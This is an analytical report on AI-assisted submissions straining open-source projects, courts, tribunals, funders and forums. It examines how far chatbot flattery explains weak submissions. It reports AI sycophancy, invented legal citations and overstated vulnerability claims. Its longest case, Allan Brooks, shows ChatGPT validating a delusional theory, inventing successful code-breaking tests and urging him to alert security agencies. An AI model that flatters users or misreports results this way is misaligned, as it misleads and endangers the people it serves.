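Maintainers prefer the controls that take the least effort. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which controls they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automated tests had the most support, at 73%, followed by closing submissions without review if they show obvious warning signs, at 71%. Disclosure of AI use had 63% support, while verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member had only 39%.

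There is little evidence on whether any of these rules work. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) identifies ten countermeasures, most commonly closing pull requests, blocking users and forbidding autonomous agents, but leaves their effects on slop and honest contributors to future research. The best result so far is an association between AI policies and how projects handle contributions. According to Rahman and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found more disclosure, fuller discussion and differences in code quality in projects that had adopted an AI policy. These projects may differ from others in many ways, so the policies may not be the cause.

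Most projects would lose little code at first if they stopped accepting contributions from strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular projects but made less than 2% of the changes. The loss could be much larger over time, because projects recruit their future maintainers from newcomers. Requiring evidence of understanding seems better suited to this problem than banning AI. Most of the 239 code reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not object to AI authorship itself. They wanted a limited change, proof of testing, an author who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged.

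### Flattery, invention and cash

Flattery could easily produce a false security report if a user who suspects a flaw asks a chatbot about it and receives an expert-sounding confirmation that they cannot check. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that many reporters seemed to "genuinely" believe they were helping, though he blamed the marketing of AI rather than its agreeableness. He was also judging strangers' sincerity from their reports.

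A chatbot can invent a vulnerability even when the user has not suggested one. In May 2026 someone scanned curl with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one. Three of the others described limitations that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug. Nobody had told the model that those flaws existed, although a request to look for vulnerabilities may itself encourage a model to report some. A person who passes on such a list is wrong because the model overstated its findings, and that fault needs a different remedy from flattery.

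The bounty explains much of the rest. It paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $57. Sending one that took a few minutes to generate made sense even for someone who knew the odds.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports rose sharply for curl but stayed flat or fell slightly for the others. Neither bounties nor AI flattery explains this difference, because the other programs also paid bounties and people reporting bugs in Ruby had access to the same chatbots. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of the cause but says the exact reason is unknown.

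Pull requests usually earn no bounty, but practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues describe people collecting accepted changes to impress employers. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues were linked to an issue, an entry in the project's public list of problems and requests. A chatbot would therefore have had to mislead most of these contributors about the quality of the fix rather than the existence of the bug. Only 4% of contributors protested when maintainers labelled or closed their work. People whom an assistant had convinced that their work was good might be expected to object more often, though some may have accepted the verdict or never returned to read it.

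## Filings at courts, patent offices and research funders

Courts have much less freedom to turn away weak submissions than journals or software projects do. An editor can reject a weak paper in a few lines, and the curl project stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that US federal courts cannot simply decline to hear cases. Judges also have to read filings by people without lawyers charitably, often overlooking technical defects. A weak lawsuit also affects the defendant, who usually pays a lawyer to answer it.

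### Lawsuits without lawyers

US courts call people who represent themselves pro se litigants. Shah and Levy counted these litigants' civil cases in federal court, excluding prisoners' cases, which follow different rules. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives Shah and Levy's newer count for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of civil filings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% |
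| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |
| 2026, as of May | 29,323 | – |

Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. Cases filed by lawyers held steady. The increase was concentrated in disputes where most of the early work is writing a complaint, such as civil rights and consumer credit, while patent infringement and securities fraud barely changed. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

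Easier drafting would produce this pattern. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved the cause, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

They also ran Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used, on 200 complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. These include complaints written by lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not include legal text. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and this largely resolves the concern about false alarms but doesn't show how much AI writing Pangram misses.

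AI writing may be more common in state courts, which handle nearly all US cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) covers a Stanford study of two California counties. More than a third of the civil suits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI writing.

### Whether the additional suits are weaker

If AI mostly drew in people with poor cases, the share of cases dismissed should rise. Shah and Levy looked at pro se cases that ended within 180 days, to give recent and older cases the same time to finish. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

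Dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500, and settlements from 390 to over 900, while the mix of outcomes hardly changed. There were about five additional dismissals for every two additional settlements. Neither outcome is a reliable measure of a claim's merit, because a defendant may settle a worthless claim when fighting it would cost more, and a judge may dismiss a good claim over a procedural mistake.

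Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found signs that AI-assisted complaints do worse. The study flagged pro se complaints with three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It then compared flagged and unflagged complaints that people had written without a court's standard form. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but a larger share of these complaints ended before the defendant answered (47.8%, compared with 39.0%). Plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments in the flagged group and 28 of 333 in the other, too few to compare.

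The two studies are compatible. The share of complaints that were flagged rose by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. If 14% of suits are 7.5 points more likely to end in dismissal, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to spot in Shah and Levy's totals. As with the journal papers, people with weak cases may simply rely on AI more.

Courts have more work even though the mix of case outcomes is the same. By the second quarter of 2025, the average pro se case, in which a party has no lawyer, generated 23.3 docket entries (the log of filings and orders) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Total pro se entries per court had risen by 158%. These figures imply that the number of pro se cases per court had nearly doubled, so more of the increase came from additional cases than from additional entries per case. Cases with lawyers also generated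 more entries, rising from 18.2 to 22.5. Courts were still finishing cases as quickly as before the pandemic, but Congress fixes the number of judges, and current guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI.

### People with sound claims

Some of the growth in filings is welcome. Arbel (2025) notes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that people never pursue most of their legal claims because going to court is too hard or expensive. AI could help people pursue more of them, but courts would then have more cases to decide.

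Some judges have noticed better filings from people without lawyers. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings and better-informed responses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She has also read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

A surge in filings can burden a court even when the filings aren't frivolous, as in Vermont. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that pro se filings there jumped from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their long-stalled green card or citizenship applications. Guides on Reddit recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in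 Vermont because its court was supposedly fast. Someone who follows that advice has a plausible grievance and, unlike an author flattered by AI, gets an independent opinion before filing.

Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter even to people who lose. If success rates hold steady while filings double, twice as many people succeed. The gain is still modest, as Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, because pro se litigants still very rarely win.

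### Invented citations

AI models sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings involving such citations. It listed 2,184 cases in October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them from 2025.

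Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody caught, and some of its growth may come from judges checking more carefully.

A case can have merit even if a filing contains invented citations. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers still win because they were right. The same story describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 over AI errors but granted part of the lawyer's motion. Invented citations in court filings, like those in preprints, are evidence of careless checking, not of flattery.

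Citations to invented cases waste time, because someone has to search for a case before concluding that it does not exist. People without lawyers are the least able to catch these citations themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

### Australia's workplace tribunal

The Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between Australian workers and employers, attributes much of its growing caseload to AI. Until 2023 it normally received just over 30,000 claims a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. It received 44,075 in the year to June 2025. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* reports that the commission had almost matched that total by the end of April 2026, with two months of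 the year left.

The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, noticed that the rise began around ChatGPT's release. Dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market, but that link is no longer clear. A preliminary study by the commission found that 40 to 50% of applicants in its main types of dismissal case use AI to prepare their claims (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026, *Drowning in dismissal claims*).

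Even with AI use on that scale, AI may not have caused all the growth. About 14,000 of the 44,000 claims in 2024–25, or 32%, were in excess of the old norm. Assuming 45% of all applicants used AI, it could explain the whole increase only if about seven in ten of those users would not have filed without it. The law firm Gadens thinks many of the additional claims have little merit, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

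Cases brought by self-represented people in Australia's Federal Court also rose, from 477 in one year to 861 in the next. The court's figures do not link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

### Encouragement from an assistant

Legal disputes provide more direct suggestions of flattery than journals or software projects do. As one explanation for weak filings, Cohen-Sasson proposes that an assistant may make a marginal claim look viable by accepting the litigant's version of events. The study cannot separate this effect from that of easier drafting. It found that 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs new to the sample, compared with 70% of other complaints. Flattery could mislead newcomers most because they have had no dismissals to correct their expectations, but easier drafting would also bring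 them in.

The most detailed allegation is in the insurer Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI. As Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, a woman settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits.

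In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" a woman's wish to challenge a settlement, ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. The company puts its costs at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to O'Neal's *New Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT Practices Law Without a License*.

If the account is accurate, it fits the definition of flattery well, because the user suggested an answer and ChatGPT endorsed it against a lawyer's sound advice. But the account comes from a company seeking money from OpenAI. The woman was also already unhappy with her lawyer, and ChatGPT did the drafting as well. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. The case was still pending in October 2026.

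The evidence in *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025) comes from a decision by Australia's Fair Work Commission rather than an opponent's allegations. Deysel, whose job had ended in October 2022, used ChatGPT to prepare a dismissal claim and filed it almost 900 days after the 21-day deadline. The tribunal called the case "hopeless" and a waste of its own and the employer's resources, according to HRD's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim*. A commentary in HR Leader concluded that ChatGPT's poor advice on the merits may have prompted or encouraged him to bring the claim.

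A chatbot that doesn't know the deadline can do as much harm as one that flatters the user. Hatcher's own test has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT wrote him a dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, made up parts of the story, and suggested how much compensation to expect, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Hatcher thinks such answers give false hope to people with poor prospects. An invented compensation figure could do that even if the model never agreed with anything the user had said.

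Opposing lawyers also see signs of high expectations. Kristin White, who defends employers at the US firm Fisher Phillips, says pro se cases can cost 10 to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, she attributes this partly to larger settlement demands and a stream of motions. She suspects that most of these plaintiffs use AI. The larger demands could reflect inflated confidence or ordinary bargaining.

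### What filers already pay

Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. Judges can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs with waivers fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards, so most of the additional plaintiffs are presumably paying.

Plaintiffs may be willing to pay the filing fee without sincerely believing in their cases or overestimating their chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plaintiff has a 20% chance of a $5,000 settlement. That chance is worth $1,000 on average, well above the fee, even if the plaintiff has almost no chance of winning in court. The fee is also the same whether the plaintiff files one motion or sixty.

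Courts can also punish bad filings. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that anyone who signs a court paper in New York, with or without a lawyer, must check it or risk sanctions. California judges have fined lawyers $7,500 and $10,000 over invented citations, according to Daily Journal's *California's legal system is sleepwalking into an AI crisis*. TechSpot reports that the chief federal judge in Minnesota ordered that any more filings from one persistent litigant would be "shredded without any additional notice".

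Australia's Fair Work Commission can make a filer pay some of the other side's costs. In March 2026, one of its deputy presidents rejected a claim involving AI use and misrepresentations, and recommended that the employer apply for costs (*Reece Hoverd v M & J D Pty. Ltd*, 2026). Under draft wording for the commission's forms, published the day before that decision, applicants would have to disclose their use of AI and check every fact, case and quotation, or risk having their case dismissed or being ordered to pay costs.

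These duties concern accuracy. The draft form has no question about applicants' chances of winning, so someone persuaded by a chatbot to bring a hopeless claim could comply with it in full.

### Patent offices and research funders

Patent applicants also pay for some of the screening. The US patent office charges for filing, search and examination, with discounts for small businesses and many individual inventors. Its April 2024 guidance on AI tools kept applicants' existing duties. They must disclose what they know that bears on whether the invention qualifies for a patent, and anyone who signs a document certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, even if AI drafted it.

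*The Lone Inventor*, a 2012 study by Gaudry that Cohen-Sasson cites, found low success rates and common errors in patent applications filed by inventors without attorneys. AI could correct some of those errors, or it could help more people apply for patents on things that are not new. A count of AI-assisted applications would not distinguish between these effects without grant rates. Court records offer only indirect evidence, because suing over a patent takes far more than applying for one. After ChatGPT's release, the pro se share of intellectual property suits rose by 0.14 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for civil rights suits.

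Research funders usually don't charge application fees, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited the number of applications instead. In July 2025 it announced a cap of six per lead researcher per calendar year, starting that September. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that some applications from such high-volume applicants were AI-generated. It worried about the strain on its reviewers, although it said relatively few researchers averaged more than six applications a year. It also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed.

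NIH's explanation is about how quickly AI lets people write, not what AI tells them about their ideas. Someone who submits 40 proposals at once is probably trying to raise the chance that one is funded, and would do so even if AI had praised none of them.

Applications to the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,058 in 2025. AI and turmoil in US research funding may both have contributed. A funder with a fixed budget has to reject a larger share of proposals when more people apply, so a falling success rate would not show that the additional proposals were weak.

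## Accounts from forum moderators and flattered users

A rejected forum post often describes the chatbot conversation that led to it, which a journal manuscript or court filing seldom does. Forum moderators therefore have the most direct evidence of flattery, but they cannot easily measure how much of their work the flattery causes.

LessWrong, which publishes essays on reasoning and AI, checks newcomers' posts before they appear. When moderators reject a post for looking AI-written, they send a standard notice warning that language models tend to agree with users whatever they say and lack the judgement to evaluate ideas. They also tell people who have developed theories of philosophy, physics or AI in long chatbot conversations that they probably won't be approved to post on those topics and should try much narrower ones. People who wrote the post themselves can appeal.

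The notice is a template, so receiving one shows only that the moderators suspected AI writing. They usually cannot know whether an assistant praised the post before its author sent it.

### What the moderators counted

In July 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then showed an average of about eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one in earlier months. Eight months later, Raemon remembered the figure as 15 to 20, so even a moderator who reads these posts every day can overestimate their number by a factor of two.

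The total workload was larger. Raemon typically found about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60, and thought the team rejected more than three-quarters of them, or over 20 a day, as AI slop. Raemon suggested that this didn't match the table because the estimate might lump together different kinds of user, and because the team often put off this tedious job, so cases piled up.

LessWrong also gets more of these posts than its size would suggest. A commenter spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. So the forum's numbers are a poor guide to other sites. Recommending a forum is also not flattery, and an AI company could stop its assistant from doing it without making the assistant more candid about the user's ideas.

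By early 2026 the "awakening" posts had become much less common. Moderators instead received reports of machine-learning experiments that users had worked on with ChatGPT for months. These looked plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Many of the users admitted that they were not experts and seemed to have made a reasonable effort to check their work. Moderators disagreed about whether a few of the reports were legitimate, so each report probably takes longer to judge than a post about a conscious chatbot.

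Later, two people in one week wrote that Claude had told them it was important for it to talk to its creators. They asked for help posting its message. Raemon suspected Opus 4.7 in particular, and thought these users were trying to do the right thing in a situation that resembled science fiction. An assistant can prompt this kind of submission without praising the user.

### LessWrong's rules on AI text

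In its first policy on AI writing, adopted in early 2025, LessWrong told authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. They also had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the text, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later barred first-time writers from using any AI text.

In practice the rule about style amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. LessWrong replaced it in 2026. Authors, including established members, must now put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in labelled blocks, and software automatically rejects their posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Light AI editing is exempt, and so are facts and arguments that an author found with AI help but wrote up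 personally.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and be able to ask why, which is difficult if the author did not write the text. Several established authors objected that they dictate their drafts, have an AI tidy them, and stand by the result. One member of the site's team replied that people, including many of the forum's most respected contributors, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stand by AI-edited text. Another moderator wanted to discourage AI text more strongly and display it more like a quotation than as part of the post.

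The new rule makes rejections even less informative about flattery, because a detector like the one used at *Organization Science* detects AI-written prose but not whether an assistant praised the idea.

### Two guides for people whose ideas an assistant has praised

Raemon asked for a standard post that might talk these users out of their belief, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* was the response. It explains that a model infers from context what the user would like to hear. If the user seems to be a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery, the model responds like the assistant in a film about that discovery. The essay estimates that a chatbot will call anything better than three out of ten "good", and advises authors to write up their ideas without AI and show the result to other people.

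It also warns that a disclaimer will not help. So many poor manifestos open by explaining why they are different that readers no longer believe this claim, even when it is true.

Two months later another member, eggsyntax (2025), wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* for people who believed they had made a scientific discovery. In the typical case, a user who has never published in the field has a long conversation with an assistant, or uses one with its memory turned on, and the assistant reassures them that they are not crazy. Some assistants treat the user's doubts as a sign that the idea is valid.

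The guide's first test takes a few minutes. The user opens a different leading model with memory and personalisation off, and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. They then attach the work and ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose it is. If the verdict is bad, they should not take it back to the original assistant, which will probably argue against it. Users who pass then state a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, publish their prediction, and run the experiment. One commenter objected that plenty of real science doesn't follow those steps. Eggsyntax agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

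Hiding the authorship is sensible because Naveed and Fain found that feedback was warmer when users said the work was their own. The first guide calls AI value judgements "pretty much fake", while the second uses one as a filter. The second seems closer to the truth for current models, which can often tell good papers from bad when the user presents them as someone else's work.

A warning does not always work, even on people who read it. One reader of the second guide recalled having half-decided that the warning did not apply, because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and having continued the project with dread. This person contacted experts, but none replied.

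### The EA Forum and a physics forum

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. The disclosures were unreliable. Some people disclosed when they did not need to, and some low-effort AI posts began with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. In July 2026 the forum switched to labelling posts automatically with Pangram.

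One regular reader complained of 15 to 20 posts on a typical day, most of them from new accounts and apparently written without human thought. The reader suspected that bots were signing up and posting on their own, in which case flattery of authors would not explain the posts. Another member described chatbots as making drafting easier, replying that with a working week of more than 60 hours, the choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it at all.

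Members of Science Forums, a general science site, blame flattery more directly. In *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, a thread started by Eise, one member described a coming wave of physics cranks who are deaf to criticism because a chatbot has egged them on. Another thought they were the same people who had always turned up with a new theory and asked for help with the maths, except that AI now padded out the idea. More candid chatbots would reduce the number of posts if chatbots create the cranks' confidence, but they would have to overcome that confidence if it was there already.

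Eise then tried to get ChatGPT to agree that time dilation, a well-tested consequence of relativity, is inconsistent. ChatGPT did not, and presented the arguments against it only as a sceptic's view. This was one informal test by someone who already knew the answer, and it used a mistake that physicists have rebutted many times, whereas a newcomer's own theory has no published rebuttals for a model to draw on.

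### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case of a flattered user is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, who had left high school without graduating. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine feature that quotes extensively from his chats, dates the start of the case to 6 May 2025. After watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the comment "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages it was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics.

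Brooks and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Milton's dates span 19 days. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and the *Amended Complaint* (2025) that Tech Justice Law Project filed for him gives 21 days. Even over 21 days, 300 hours averages more than 14 hours a day.

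Brooks doubted the theory throughout and, according to the complaint, asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. On 13 May he asked whether the discovery existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT replied that he had written working code and cracked 1,024-bit encryption keys. After his brother said Brooks seemed manic, ChatGPT told Brooks that his brother had not seen the evidence.

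He contacted institutions because of the supposed code-breaking. ChatGPT told him that he had shown digital security could be broken, and that he should alert Public Safety Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the US National Security Agency. On 15 May he wrote to the police, the NSA and others, enclosing disclosure documents that ChatGPT had prepared. The complaint also lists the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also messaged cryptographers across North America and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, called himself an independent researcher on his LinkedIn profile.

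Only one expert answered Brooks, sent him some puzzles to crack, and then stopped replying. ChatGPT told Brooks that nobody was responding because the discovery was so serious, and that he had a moral obligation to escalate. It also said that a security agency was probably watching him. Later it claimed to have decoded a signal from deep space, and he contacted the astronomer Jill Tarter and dozens of junior researchers, none of whom replied.

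Brooks stopped believing in his theory after a second exchange with another chatbot, Google's Gemini. In the first, which the complaint does not mention, Gemini said that if the theory worked, he would be a genius of an almost unprecedented kind. On 24 May he realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so he opened a new chat and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He then spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT agreed that none of it was true.

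Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. Milton reports that the tools rated ChatGPT as agreeing unwaveringly in 86% of them and as telling Brooks he was special in 91%. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. But OpenAI had finished withdrawing its widely criticized April update before Brooks asked about pi, so that update cannot be the whole explanation.

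The chat log is strong evidence of what ChatGPT told him, but it is harder to tell which part of that made him write to the NSA. Besides praising him, ChatGPT reported successful tests that had never happened, chose the recipients and drafted the messages. Someone who believed the world's encryption was broken would have good reason to warn the authorities even if nobody had called him a genius. Four old friends had also responded enthusiastically to his screenshots, and he hoped to make money from a patent.

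### Why these accounts mislead about frequency

Nolan notes that by October 2025 researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusion after long chatbot conversations, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. A support group that Brooks helps to run had more than 200 members by January 2026. Neither number is a rate, and both leave out anyone who never told their story. People who join a support group on their own behalf do so only after they stop believing the chatbot. In most of these cases, the person may not have submitted anything to anyone.

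Forum moderators have a different blind spot, because they see only the people who submit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a month have a weak theory and that 200 of them would post it if chatbots did not exist. Chatbots talk 150 of those 200 out of posting and encourage the other 50, along with 60 people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Chatbots have then cut the number of weak posts from 200 to 110, but moderators might reasonably conclude that flattery has increased it, because every post they receive comes from someone a chatbot encouraged.

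The number of such posts rose sharply at LessWrong, so a net reduction of that kind is unlikely there. But assistants do dissuade some people from posting. A commenter on the forum's first AI policy asked a model how a specialist would react to a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished." Moderators would not have known about the draft if the commenter had not mentioned it.

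People also repeat striking failures more than quiet successes. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* observed that people often bring up chatbots that encouraged suicide, but never a study in which 3% of users spontaneously said a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. Others pointed out that the study's data came from late 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's assistants. The imbalance is still real, and a newspaper would not have covered Brooks if ChatGPT had told him on the first evening that his idea was wrong.

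Other biases lead moderators to undercount flattered authors. Moderators recognise them mainly by their AI prose and odd vocabulary, so they miss those who write well and those whose posts never mention a chatbot.

### What a better log would record

LessWrong publishes its rejected posts with the reasons for rejection, one of which is that the author seems to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap". Anyone can count the posts rejected for this reason, but moderators choose it by reading the post, without knowing what the AI assistant told the author.

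A more useful log would cover both accepted and rejected posts and record how many minutes a moderator spent on each. It would keep the judgement of merit separate from the AI-detector score. Before learning the decision, authors would estimate their chance of acceptance and say whether they had asked an assistant for its opinion, which one, and what it replied. They would also say whether they had planned to post before asking, and who suggested the forum. The EA Forum's experience with disclosure suggests that many answers would be unreliable, so moderators would need to ask some authors for the conversation itself.

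The log would also have to include people who decided not to post. LessWrong's editor saves drafts automatically, so the site could count abandoned drafts and ask a sample of the writers why they stopped. To find out whether candid feedback changes the decision to post, the site could show a random half of new authors the fresh-chat test before they submit, then compare how many in each half go ahead and how many of their posts the moderators accept. This would still miss people who drop an idea before opening an account, and only the companies that run the assistants have records of those people's conversations.

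## Who bears the cost

Few screening institutions record how long they spend on each submission, so estimates of the burden come mostly from surveys of the people who read them, many of whom are volunteers.

### Volunteer readers

Peer reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours reviewing in 2020. *A billion-dollar donation* values the US share at $1.5 billion, based on 3.6 million reviews and a wage of $69.25 an hour, which implies six hours per review. *Scientific sinkhole* gives a median of four hours for a first review, worth $179 in wages, and two more for a revised version. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites an older survey with a median of five hours and a mean of nine, and an estimate of about $6 billion for all peer review. These figures include reviews of good papers as well as bad ones, and many reviewers do the work as part of a salaried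 academic job.

The load is uneven. The typical respondent in *Scientific sinkhole* spent about 30 hours a year on reviews. But one of the 14 conference organisers interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) said committee members each get 8 to 15 papers for a single conference. At four hours per paper, that would take 32 to 60 hours.

Moderating a paper on a preprint server takes much less time than peer review. Suppose a server receives 1,000 extra weak papers a month and a moderator needs ten minutes to judge each one. The extra work would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job, and cost about $11,500 at the US reviewers' wage. If flattery prompted a tenth of those papers, it would account for 17 of the hours, and if it prompted half, 83. Nobody knows which is closer. A journal would spend more time on the same papers. If it sent just one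 in twenty to two reviewers, at four hours per reviewer, those 50 papers alone would take 400 hours.

Weak papers can also make good ones slower to judge. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh that moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day and could often spot a hopeless paper at a glance. Now they may have to follow the argument to find out that it makes no sense. An extra two minutes on each of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would add up to about 1,350 hours, eight times the total in the illustration.

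Many open-source maintainers are also unpaid. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* quotes a report by the psychologist Miranda Heath that puts the share at 60%. The figure presumably comes from someone else's survey, because Heath reviewed earlier research, analysed 57 texts from the open-source community and talked to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The reasons given would exist without AI. The most common were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile.

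AI-written submissions can make burnout among open-source maintainers worse. In its summary of Heath's research, the Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers, links burnout to high demand, low reward and a sense of unfairness. A careless pull request adds to the demand and the unfairness. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of code reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Rémi Verschelde, who helps run the open-source game engine Godot, called AI slop "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in a post cited by Raskin and colleagues.

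Some maintainers have also lost the part of the work they liked. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' code because the mistakes showed what each person had misunderstood. AI now hides those mistakes, and one mentor felt they were doing "free work for robots". Another reported that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout.

Automated reviewers may not relieve maintainers. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. Pull requests and review work rose sharply at first. Human contributions later fell, but the increase in bot pull requests lasted. Maintainers handled human pull requests faster and bot ones more slowly, and the researchers conclude that the total burden grew. Flattery is unlikely to have caused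 the bot submissions.

### Staff, hosting and software

Institutions need money as well as volunteers. According to Boboris, arXiv's submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. The 2023 rate was about 14 for every 100, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of ticket. arXiv's staff has grown from 21 in 2023 to nearly 30, a much smaller increase than in submissions.

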